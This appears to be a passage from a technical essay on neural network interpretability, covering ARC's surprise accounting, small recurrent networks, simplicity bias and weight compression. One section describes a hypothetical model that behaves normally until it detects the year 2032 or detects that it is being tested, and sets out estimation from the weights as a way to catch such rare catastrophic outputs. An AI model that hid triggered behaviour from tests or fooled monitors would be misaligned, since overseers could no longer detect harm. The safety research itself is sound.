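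ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes/no inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 combinations of inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so there are 256 bits of surprise. Suppose the explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only 0.415 bits of surprise, and the total, including the 1 bit for the explanation, falls to about 107.

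The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit copies the top half with every AND and OR swapped and each of the eight inputs reversed, so it always computes the opposite, and one of the two halves must be TRUE. Confirming this takes 7 comparisons of gates and 15 checks of possible NOT positions. Adding one bit for the last gate brings the explanation to 23 bits, and no surprise remains. A random circuit of the same shape would pass all 23 checks about once in 8 million tries. The designer fixed exactly those 23 choices when building the circuit, so there is no reason to look for a shorter explanation.

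The sum resembles a two-part code, but a two-part code would replace this circuit with a simpler one that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. The 23 bits measure what it takes to explain this particular circuit, whose function, "always TRUE", has almost no complexity. Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has less total surprise.

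The figures depend on what else the circuit could have been. In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a reader asked why noticing the OR gate counts as only 1 bit. The reply was that the example allows only AND and OR gates and treats them as equally likely, which is somewhat arbitrary, and that this problem was still unresolved. Which alternatives to consider is much less obvious for a real network than for a circuit with two kinds of gate.

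ARC counts a trained network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. If one in a million random settings of the weights did as well as the trained network, selecting such a setting would take about 20 bits. The number of bits of optimisation can't exceed the number of bits in the weight file, because selection can't fix more than the whole file.

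### A network with ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) presents trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights as tests for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. ARC has worked longest on the networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For a list of two numbers, that is the position of the smaller one.

The network for two numbers is recurrent. It reads the numbers one at a time and keeps a memory of two hidden units between steps. At every step, each unit multiplies the new number and the old values of both units by weights, adds the results and applies ReLU. After the second number, the network computes a score for each position from the two units. The network has two weights for the new number, four for the old values and four for the scores.

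ARC also built a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. After this network has read x₀ and then x₁, one unit holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for position 0 is the first of these minus the second, which always equals x₁ − x₀. The score for position 1 is x₀ − x₁. Position 0 therefore has the higher score exactly when x₀ is the smaller number.

The trained network does nearly the same with less tidy weights. Rescaling its units, which leaves the function unchanged, makes the weights for the new number exactly 1 and −1, and the other eight have the same signs as in the perfect version. The score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 then has the form

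a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Their values depend on the sign of x₀ and on which units are active at the end, which gives six cases. In four of them only one unit is active. The two numbers are then far enough apart that knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the remaining two cases both units are active and the numbers may be almost equal, so the network needs a₀ and a₁ to be almost equal as well. They agree to about one part in 2,048.

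The surprise in this explanation comes from three sets of checks:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights and for whether each of the four weights on old values is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four cases with one active unit.
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the two cases with both units active. Two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 by chance about once in 2¹¹ times, which makes 11 bits for each case.

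The total is about 40 bits. Almost no surprise remains, because the explanation also predicts how often the network is wrong. The network errs only when the two numbers are so close that the mismatch between a₀ and a₁ reverses the answer. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, this happens about once in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs, while calculating it takes a handful of operations.

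ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to bring a₀ and a₁ together. It therefore considers the network fully understood. A stricter count would give 36 bits, because the first set of checks already settles the 4 comparisons, since the ratio of a₀ to a₁ in each case with one active unit is the size of one of the weights on old values. Both figures are far below the 320 bits needed to store ten weights at 32 bits each.

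This explanation meets ARC's formal standard, and a person can follow it. But it goes through the cases one by one, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps. As the list gets longer, such an explanation would soon contain more bits of surprise than the weight file has bits, so ARC would not count it as understanding.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network that ARC analysed finds the second-largest of three numbers. It has four hidden units and 32 weights, and it is right for 98.5% of lists. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights so that one calculation could cover several cases. Estimating the accuracy this way was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the network with ten weights. The analysis again showed how to build a better network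 by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

A network with 16 hidden units and 432 weights finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC put substantial effort into understanding this network but did not fully succeed. The task can be described in one sentence, and a few lines of code do it perfectly. Describing the network's exact function takes more bits than describing the task, because the description has to cover the lists that the network gets wrong. The 432 weights still fit in 13,824 bits, less than two kilobytes. Over the ten steps, the units can switch on and off in up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, which is too many to check one by one.

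ARC looked instead for units with a recognisable role and found five. Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if all the numbers have been negative). Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. At the next step, unit 2 takes on the sum of these two values, and unit 4 takes on the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds that sum.

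Unit 7 holds the current maximum minus the latest number. Units 6 and 1 hold similar values, but unit 6 leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum and unit 1 leaves out the third-latest. These values help with the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that has 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy.

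The analysis of the trained network stopped there. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that don't separate into small groups. ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated units. Above all, knowing what the five units do isn't enough to deduce that the network is right 95.3% of the time instead of, say, 80%.

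One reader has since gone further, reporting in the comments on *AlgZoo* that four units closely follow a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the number of steps since the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in those units, but the commenter had not yet looked at ten of the other units.

Martin Keane studied the whole network and found that disabling almost any unit greatly lowers its accuracy. Setting all inputs except the two largest to zero raises the accuracy to 100%, so the network's mistakes come from the smaller numbers. According to Keane, the memory moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the angle it has reached encodes a position. A correction about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Another participant asked whether Keane could turn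 this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with a method that treats the network as 90 separate linear calculations, one for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, but he did not estimate the accuracy. The later posts that ARC had published by November 2026 do not report a full explanation of this network either.

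By ordinary standards, Keane's account is a fair explanation. It names the quantities that the network tracks and describes how the network gets the answer from them. ARC's standard is stricter because the account must yield the right accuracy, and looser because nobody has to be able to follow it. The 432-weight network shows that a full explanation can be hard to find even when the task is trivial, the weights fit in two kilobytes and the result need not be readable. Given Keane's account, it doesn't show that people can't understand small networks.

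### Using an estimate that nobody reads

People who want to understand a network usually want to know more than how accurate it is. A loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused, and a developer may want to know what a model would do with more freedom than it had in tests. If the explanation is no easier to understand than the weights, neither learns anything by looking at it. They could fairly say that what ARC calls an "explanation" solves a different problem from theirs.

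ARC replies that some important questions can be answered with just a number. Suppose a developer has a program that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and wants to know how often the model would produce a catastrophic one. Testing can miss such outputs if they are rare or if the model can detect that it is being tested. *Low probability estimation* gives an example from a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, in which a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If developers could estimate the chance of a catastrophic output well enough from the weights, they could train the model until that estimate was acceptably low. Nobody would have to read the explanation behind the estimate or see the model misbehave.

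*Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain. Suppose the labelling program labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. About 3 million test runs are enough to estimate the three separate chances, while finding a single catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

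In the same example, if the three conditions always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. A heuristic explanation treats conditions as independent until someone points out a connection, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how thoroughly the algorithm has searched for connections. A person who can't read the explanation would have difficulty noticing that a connection is missing.

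ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an algorithm with a suitable explanation can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation may be at most a constant factor longer than the weights. ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it can't simply contain the answer. If the conjecture is true, ARC expects estimates for trained networks to do much better than sampling, because trained networks have more structure to exploit.

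So far the evidence comes mostly from untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method that estimates the average output of a wide network with random weights more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. It calculates the averages and correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. Random weights contain no learned structure, so the method needs no explanation of them. For trained networks, the paper suggests that the explanation could describe a more structured distribution from which the weights look like a random draw. Such a description would also compress the weights, so on this proposal a shorter account of the weights and a better explanation would be the same thing.

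In experiments with trained language models of one to four layers, Hilton's team found that methods using the weights estimated rare outputs better than plain sampling, but more sophisticated tests that ignored the weights did better still. ARC has set outsiders a related problem, also about networks with random weights, in a public contest with AIcrowd. For the 432-weight network, ARC would regard even matching plain sampling as a major breakthrough.

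ARC also takes seriously the possibility that nobody can extract an explanation from finished weights, because cryptographic obfuscation could in principle defeat any efficient algorithm. Its plan is to run an explaining algorithm alongside training, which records each piece of structure as training adds it. If this took as much computation as training, the total would double. The estimating algorithm would not have to verify the explanation. ARC would instead rely on showing that the estimates are accurate on average over many training runs. The June 2026 overview of this plan says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of finding and using structure.

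Even a perfect estimator would only work on questions that somebody had put into a form a computer can evaluate. The question of how often a model produces an output that a program labels as catastrophic has that form, provided that the model can't fool the program, but the question of what the model is trying to do does not. According to the overview, the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is choosing what to train models towards. ARC would also like to detect when a model performs well for the wrong reasons, which is closer to what people usually want from an explanation, but nobody has yet stated this goal as a precise conjecture.

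## Where arguments about obfuscation change from one measure to another

Some researchers in this debate have evidence about which functions training favours, while others have evidence about how far weights compress or how often people manage to explain a network. An argument goes wrong if it uses evidence about one measure to draw a conclusion about another without stating what connects them. Two simplified arguments, one hopeful and one gloomy, show where these connections are missing. Both are reconstructions, and most people in the debate say more than this, with some supplying the missing steps.

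### The hopeful argument

1. Training favours functions with short descriptions. (Function complexity)
2. *Missing premise:* If ordinary training gives a network a simple function, the network's weights also compress well. (From function complexity to weight complexity)
3. So the weights are simple. (Weight complexity)
4. *Missing premise:* If ordinary training produces weights that compress well, people can turn the compressed form into an account they can follow. (From weight complexity to explanation length)
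5. So people can read the network, and it isn't obfuscated. (Explanation length)

The two missing premises are as weak as they can be. They apply only to networks produced by ordinary training, and the argument fails for any such network that violates either one.

The inequalities between the measures can't replace premise 2, because they guarantee only that some setting of the weights is about as simple as the function, and training may end at a different setting. "Compress" also has to mean something a person can do with only the weight file. A training script and seed that reproduce the weights exactly don't count, because that person has no practical way to find them.

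Some networks that ordinary training did not produce are clear exceptions to Premise 4. A network compiled from a scrambled password check has a short description, but no reader can find the password in it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but trained networks could be exceptions of another kind. For example, the compressed image networks that Lillicrap and Kording describe were unreadable even though nobody had deliberately encrypted them.

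### The gloomy argument

1. Nobody has managed to explain the network. (Explanation length)
2. *Missing premise:* If the weights had a simple structure, somebody would have explained the network by now. (From explanation length to weight complexity)
3. So the weights hold no simple structure. (Weight complexity)
4. *Missing premise:* If the weights hold no simple structure, reading them tells a person little that testing the network would not. (From weight complexity back to explanation length)
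5. So the network is as good as obfuscated. (Explanation length, now for every question a reader might ask)

Whether somebody would have explained the network by now depends on how good the search has been. Suppose we initially give a network a 50% chance of having a simple structure. If researchers would find such a structure 30% of the time when it exists, their failure to find one lowers the chance to 41%. If they would find it 90% of the time, their failure lowers the chance to 9%. The early failures to find a clear pattern in the network that multiplies modulo 113 were misleading.

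Premise 4 is doubtful because people can often use information that has no short description, such as a table of random answers. Anyone can read through the table to see whether any answer is 7. If a network stored its facts in such a readable form, inspecting it would reveal rare behaviour that tests might miss.

The hopeful and gloomy arguments rely on the same link between compressibility and readability. The hopeful argument requires that compressible weights are always readable. It follows that unreadable weights are never compressible, which is what the gloomy argument requires, apart from the words "by now". Evidence against this link would weaken both arguments.

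### Why the change is easy to miss

People use the word "simple" for functions, weights and explanations. "Training finds simple solutions" could be a claim about any of the three, and a listener may take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

The measures also roughly agree in the best-known examples. The addition network computes a function that can be written in one line, can be replaced by a network with a thousandth of its weights, and can be explained in less than a page. But these examples are well known because somebody managed to explain them. A network that computes a simple function but that nobody could explain is less interesting to publish, so the best-known examples probably make the measures look more closely connected than they are.

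Researchers often use the same stand-in for different measures. They run compression programs on lists of outputs to estimate function complexity, and on weight files to estimate weight complexity. Another common stand-in is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A linear model multiplies each input by one weight and adds up the results, so its weights are the coefficients of its function, and a low norm describes both. In a network with hidden units, the norm can change while the function stays the same. For example, if a unit contributes 3 × max(0, 2x + 1), the squares of 3, 2 and 1 add up to 14. Rescaling the unit to 1.5 × max(0, 4x + 2) raises the sum to 22.25 without changing the function.

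A theorem about the shortest program for a function doesn't automatically apply to the weights that compute the function, or to an explanation that a person can follow. Kolmogorov complexity adds to the confusion because its exact definition can be applied to a function, a weight file or the text of an explanation. Each then has a complexity in bits, and the three appear to share a single scale and the same theorems.

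### Simple classes and simple models

Philosophers have described a similar change of meaning in explanations of why neural networks do well on new data. Networks often fit their training data perfectly, errors included, and still handle new cases well. This behavior, called benign interpolation, surprised statisticians because a perfect fit usually means that a model has learned noise. The common explanation is that training picks a simple model from the many that fit the data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that this explanation has a gap, because the classical theory of learning is about a different kind of simplicity.

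In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models, such as all the functions a given network architecture can compute. A class is simple if it has low capacity, which roughly means that it can't fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is finite and there are enough training examples, with high probability every model in the class has about the same error rate on new data as on the training data. This holds even for a small class made up entirely of complicated models. The curves sin(αx), however, form a class of infinite capacity, although they differ only in the number α.

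A standard calculation shows why a guarantee about a network's accuracy depends on the class the network was chosen from. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a code for networks before they see any data. Alice then finds a network with a 100,000-bit description that labels a million randomly chosen photographs correctly. A network that is wrong about at least 7% of all photographs would label a million correctly with a probability of at most 0.93^1,000,000, or about 10^−31,517. Fewer than 10^30,104 networks have descriptions of 100,000 bits or less. The probability that at least one network this inaccurate labels all million correctly is therefore below 10^−1,400, so Alice's network is almost certainly wrong less than 7% of the time. The calculation uses the short description only to limit the number of candidates. Any other list of 10^30,104 networks fixed in advance would give the same guarantee,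 however complicated those networks were.

The classical theory can't explain benign interpolation, because networks that can fit random labels belong to a class with far too much capacity. Newer explanations therefore rely on properties of the individual model, such as a low norm, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling these properties "simplicity" makes a new assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. They have found no theorem that connects such a property to success on new data in the way the classical theory does for classes. The closest candidates are error bounds for networks that compress well, but these are useful only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under a code chosen beforehand, which is itself an assumption about the data.

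That assumption may be true of photographs, for example, and Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to defend it. They don't deny that training favours simple models, and they make no claim about whether people can read networks. The hopeful argument starts from the claim that a network's function is simple, and their criticism means we can't infer this just from the network doing well on new data. The classical theory doesn't support that inference, because it concerns classes and because a model can do well without any guarantee. Measuring which functions networks learn gives better evidence.

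### Explanations as short functions

Rao moves from function complexity to readability by definition. Rao defines explanations as functions that approximate the network's function, and an explanation counts as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below a threshold that represents what a person can understand.

This gives strange results as a measure of readability. Perfect play at Go counts as interpretable at quite a low threshold, and so does the function that returns a secret when given the right password. Rao proves that any function this simple has a perfect explanation that is equally simple, but someone who has only a scrambled program for the function can't find that explanation. The plain and scrambled programs compute the same function, so no measure defined on functions can distinguish them. Rao also calls random functions inherently unexplainable, although anyone can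 look up an entry in a table of random answers.

Rao uses weight complexity as a practical estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed. For a neural network, the estimate is essentially the number of weights times the bits needed for each. This is a correct upper limit, but a later proof also uses it as a lower limit. The proof's conclusion is that an explanation from a simpler class of models must have some error, which grows with the size of the original network. The addition network is a counterexample, because the much smaller compiled network gives exactly the same answers.

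Rao also concludes that no regulations can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. But the underlying theorem guarantees only that an explanation will be wrong on at least one input. If it is wrong on just one input out of 2¹²⁸, the error may be negligible for a film recommendation but disastrous for a system that an attacker can probe. Rao leaves measures that better fit human thinking for future work.

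### Short algorithms

A description of an algorithm, unlike a description of a function, has to include the steps. In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) defines an algorithm as a diagram of arrows, each labelled with an operation such as "divide and take the remainder". A program implements the algorithm if it can be built by replacing every arrow with a smaller program that carries out that arrow's operation.

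A list of all a network's matrices in order would also meet this definition. Seiller objects that such a list tells us too little to count as an algorithm in the usual sense, because an algorithm should be both "succinct and intelligible". But Seiller's added formal condition covers only succinctness. The algorithm has to be much shorter than the program, for instance no longer than the square root of the program's length. Seiller suggests that a network with such an algorithm is explainable in a strong sense, although the condition doesn't require that a reader be able to understand the algorithm.

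A network that people can explain doesn't necessarily have a short algorithm, and the addition network is an example. Under the square-root rule, the algorithm for its 7.25 million bits of weights could be at most about 2,700 bits long. Seiller connects succinctness with Kolmogorov complexity by assuming that a fixed procedure turns the algorithm back into the exact program. Under that assumption, if the network's starting weights came from coin flips, the algorithm would need about 3,875 bits for the order of the neurons alone, so the network would fail the test even though people can explain it. A long program that checks a scrambled password could pass because its algorithm has only a few steps, even though following them doesn't reveal the password.

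Seiller also proves that succinct algorithms are rare. Under the square-root rule, fewer than one in 2^998,000 programs of a million bits has one, because there are far fewer short algorithms than programs. Seiller infers that we should not expect a succinct algorithm for a generic setting of a network's weights. This doesn't support the gloomy argument, because trained weights are not a random sample of all possible weights. Seiller doesn't claim they are, and leaves open whether trained networks have succinct algorithms.

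### Stating the missing premise

Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate compression from understanding. They point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand, so only some compressed descriptions are explanations. In their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, they conjecture that people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of intelligent systems of a certain class (the strong form), or at least most of the important behaviour (the weak form).

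The conjecture implies that networks rely on few or no "alien concepts", meaning concepts that nobody can translate into human terms. A network may still use concepts that people don't have yet, if people can learn them from a good explanation. In the strong version, people can take as long as they need and use notes and other tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that they offer no argument for the conjecture and ask others to make it precise, then prove or refute it. They have not yet defined the class of systems it covers or how to measure "most" of the behaviour. The conjecture also needs a stricter definition of "understand", because with unlimited time and paper a person could work through any program by hand, even a scrambled one, without learning anything useful from it. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, while the hopeful argument depends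 on people being able to find it.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* uses the weak form of the conjecture to design a method, but does not assume it in any proof. The paper divides the bits needed to explain a network into those that describe its parts and their connections, and those that relate the parts to concepts the reader already has. Compression helps only when it saves at least as many bits of description as it adds in interpretation. Suppose reorganising a network cuts the description from 10,000 bits to 6,000 but raises the bits needed for interpretation from 2,000 to 7,000. The total rises from 12,000 to 13,000, so the shorter description makes a worse explanation.

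The conjecture is about the choice of code. The paper proves that if the shorter of two descriptions in the code is never the harder one to interpret, then compressing the network can only improve the explanation. This condition expresses mathematically the missing link between compression and interpretation, so anyone who uses the method can see what they would have to establish. Nobody can yet check the condition for a large network, because how hard a description is to interpret depends on the reader, and researchers have studied this difficulty much less than the length of descriptions.

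The paper adds that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, researchers will be able to tell because no compression will succeed. In practice, they would know only that their own search had failed. To conclude that no simpler interpretation exists, they would have to assume, as the gloomy argument does, that a better description would have been found by now.

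## Whether a simple function comes with simple weights

The hopeful argument assumes that if ordinary training gives a network a simple function, the network's weights also compress well. Researchers have measured function complexity mostly in tiny networks, and weight compression mostly in language models, whose functions are too large to score for complexity. Only a few experiments examine the weights of networks that compute a function with a known short description.

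### What random weights compute

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* reports an experiment that needs no training. The network had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. Seven inputs allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, functions, and the network can probably compute almost all of them, since it learned 1,000 randomly chosen ones perfectly. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one computed. Some functions came up many times, although there would almost certainly have been no repeats if every function were equally likely.

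These functions were mostly simple. The researchers scored each function's list of 128 answers with a Lempel-Ziv measure. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its score K(f), in line with the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that don't depend on the function. A fit to the data gave a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, so ten more points of complexity lower the ceiling on a function's probability about 14 times.

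A bound of this form holds because a likely function has a short description. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the layout and the rule for drawing random weights. In principle, they can calculate the probability of every function and agree on a code that gives likely functions short codewords. A function with a probability of one in a thousand needs about 10 bits, and in general f needs about −log₂ P(f) bits. Describing the layout and the rule adds only a constant number of bits, so a function with high Kolmogorov complexity can't be likely. For the Lempel-Ziv score, which is only a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the bound is an empirical finding.

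The bound rules out complex functions that come up often, but it allows simple functions that almost never come up. P(f) is also the fraction of weight settings that compute f, so −log₂ P(f) measures weight complexity in the same way as in the volume argument. The bound is therefore another way to state that a network's function can't be much more complex than its weights. The hopeful argument depends on the reverse, that the weights can't be much more complex than the function. Functions found by random sampling do tend to lie close to the bound, which is encouraging, but sampling would almost always miss simple functions far below it.

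### More complex functions to choose from

A random network may usually compute a complex function even if every simple function is more likely than every complex one, because there are so many more complex functions. The number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. Suppose the probability of a single function is proportional to 2^(−0.9K), where K is its complexity. A particular function with complexity 20 is then 2⁹⁰ times as likely as one with complexity 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions with complexity 120, so the network is about a thousand times as likely to compute a function with complexity 120 as one with complexity 20. If the probability is proportional to 2^(−K) instead, all levels of complexity are equally likely.

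We can't tell from the fitted value of 0.38 which effect is stronger, because Lempel-Ziv scores aren't true bits and the fitted line is an upper bound rather than an average. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* measured the outcome directly in ten-layer networks that used the hyperbolic tangent instead of ReLU, because larger random weights weaken these networks' bias towards simple functions. At a weight scale of 1, all levels of complexity appeared about equally often. At a scale of 8, nearly all random networks computed complex functions, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

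An even spread over levels of complexity is a weaker result than "random networks are simple". It is still very different from the spread for functions chosen at random, almost all of which have nearly maximal complexity.

This difference strongly affected what the networks learned. The researchers trained both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any set of 64 answers, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing on the rest. When the correct function was simple, networks with the strong bias usually found a function even simpler than that. Networks with the weak bias usually found one that was too complex, and they made many more mistakes. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds did badly.

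The researchers also used the random networks to predict how complex the functions found by training would be. A function that is wrong on 10% of all inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples perfectly. The researchers combined probabilities like this with how often random networks reached each level of complexity, and the predictions closely matched the training results. This makes it plausible that the bias comes largely from the parameter-function map rather than from gradient descent. For networks that classify small images, the researchers could measure complexity only roughly, by the density of the boundaries between classes. Larger starting weights again gave more complex functions and more errors on new images.

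### Where the bias comes from

How strongly a network favours simple functions depends on its architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this with networks that take the two coordinates of a point in a picture and output its shade of grey, so each random setting of the weights produces one picture. They scored each picture by its amount of fine detail, the degree of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three scores agreed closely.

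ReLU networks produced smooth, simple pictures at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh, sine or bell-curve units, the pictures became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Complexity fell with residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and with layer normalisation (which rescales the activity in each layer). Multiplying activations with one another raised it, and adding units to each layer made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any level of detail. Its random pictures looked like static, and it was useless in practice because it had no bias to guide its output between training examples.

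They conclude that a network's layout determines which level of complexity it favours, and that popular layouts happen to favour a low one. Layouts that favour high complexity can do better on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic. Addition modulo 113 counts as complex here because its sudden drop from 112 to 0 takes many high-frequency waves to describe, yet a nine-character program can compute it. A preference for smooth functions is therefore only partly a preference for functions with short descriptions.

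The amount of data also affects which function a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest two-part code, which describes a rule and then the labels given that rule. Suppose a network can sort photographs of land birds and water birds by the background or by the bird itself. Describing the background rule takes 1,000 bits, and each label then takes 0.3 bits more than it would with perfect knowledge. The bird rule takes 4,000 bits but only 0.1 extra bits per label. The background rule gives the shorter total up to 15,000 photographs, after which the bird rule does.

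Marty and colleagues tested this prediction with pictures of handwritten digits. In one setting, a digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue to the answer. In another, the picture contained a watermark that was a very good clue, but only for a network that had memorised a set of watermarks. As the data grew, the networks switched from simpler clues to more complex ones, much as an ideal compressor would.

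Training therefore favours functions that are no more complex than the data justify. For a language model trained on trillions of words, the data may justify an extremely complex function. For small networks and simple tasks, the experiments with seven inputs support the first step of the hopeful argument, but they don't show that a language model's function is simple in absolute terms.

### How much slack the weights have

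For large networks, researchers have better measurements of the weights. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the volume of nearby, almost equally good weights shrinks as the tolerated loss shrinks. If a network has only two weights and its loss exceeds the minimum by w₁² + w₂², the settings with an excess below ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is proportional to ε. If the second weight makes no difference and the excess is just w₁², the settings form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. In general the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. For a network with d weights, λ is d/2 if they all matter in the way the disc's do, and smaller if some are redundant.

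Halving the tolerated loss shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2^λ, so describing a good enough setting takes about λ more bits. Urdshals and colleagues turn this into a theorem about two-part codes. Alice sends Bob a description of the weights and then n examples encoded with their help. Differences in loss much smaller than 1/n don't pay for themselves over n examples, so she describes the weights just precisely enough to keep the excess loss near 1/n. Compared with the best code for somebody who already knows the true source of the data, her message is longer by

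λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus an amount that stays bounded as n grows. Here m is a whole number that depends on the shape of the low-loss region. For large n the first term dominates, and each doubling of the data adds about λ bits. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true source exactly, which is unrealistic for text.

A less formal argument in the same paper connects λ with rounding. Weights with little slack need finer rounding to keep the loss within a given limit, and the number of bits per weight should be about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε). Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, using published copies saved throughout training. For each copy, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They estimated λ separately, by letting the weights drift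 at random near their trained values and recording how much the loss rose.

Over a large part of training, the two measurements closely followed a straight line (R² = 0.98), although the fit leaves out some of the saved copies. Both rose during training, so the models became harder to compress as they learned. The tolerance of 0.5 is generous, since it typically lowers the probability a model assigns to the correct next word by about 40%, but stricter and looser limits gave similar results. The estimates of λ are less certain than the fit suggests, because they depend on the settings of the procedure and nobody knows the true value for a large transformer.

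The Pythia results show that two measures of weight complexity agree. The study did not measure function complexity, so the results don't connect it with either measure. A rising λ may simply mean that the models were learning more about text and that their functions were becoming more complex too.

λ also doesn't show how the weights are organised. Rotating the addition network's lists of 128 numbers changes neither its answers nor any volume, so λ is the same whether each number in the list has one clear role or a mixture of many. λ can detect one kind of disorder, duplication. If a network needs two separate copies of the same calculation, more weights have to be right than if it used one copy twice, which usually leaves less slack.

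### Weights that simplify during training

Modular arithmetic allows a closer test, because the function has a known short program. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113. For addition and multiplication, the layers were the same sizes as in the network that Nanda and colleagues had explained. At many points in training, DeMoss and colleagues compressed the weights by replacing each matrix with a few of its strongest patterns where this saved space, rounding the numbers, and running bzip2, a standard compression program. They searched for the combination of settings that gave the smallest file while changing the loss by less than 1.

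The file grew while the network memorised its training examples and shrank as it began to get new examples right. This happened for all four operations, with results averaged over six random starts. Networks trained without regularisation (added pressure towards simpler weights) also memorised the examples, but their files stayed large and they never learned to handle new ones, even though their data also followed a simple rule.

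Part of the fall in file size may be a direct result of how DeMoss and colleagues trained the networks. Besides using weight decay, they added random noise to the weights, which makes fine detail useless, and penalised matrices that combine many patterns. Both methods push the weights towards the kind of simplicity that their compressor exploits. The measured size also depends on the compression method. Running bzip2 on the raw weights gave almost the same size throughout training, and rounding alone did not reveal the rise and fall in some networks trained with only weight decay.

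The final weights were still far from simple in absolute terms. According to the paper, the method compresses 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches. That would reduce the addition network's 7.25 million bits to roughly 200,000, which is more than twice the size of a complete table of answers and thousands of times the size of the one-line program. A better compressor might shrink the weights much further, so this doesn't refute the hopeful argument. But nobody has shown that the weights compress to anything near the length of the program, even in the argument's most favourable example.

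*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) counted how many independent directions in each weight matrix a small network needs to keep its outputs nearly unchanged. In all 45 runs, this number began to fall only after accuracy on new examples had started to rise. Forcing the matrices to use few directions did not make the network learn the rule sooner. This evidence suggests that the function improves first and the weights simplify later, so a network may have a simple function and needlessly complex weights if training stops in between.

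### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They looked inside pairs of networks that produce the same picture, one bred by people and the other trained by gradient descent.

The bred networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small network that takes the position of a pixel, including its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor picked the most interesting ones. The site then produced the next generation by randomly changing the weights of the networks that drew them and occasionally adding units or connections. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue. Nobody started with a fixed target, and over many generations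 visitors evolved pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, among others.
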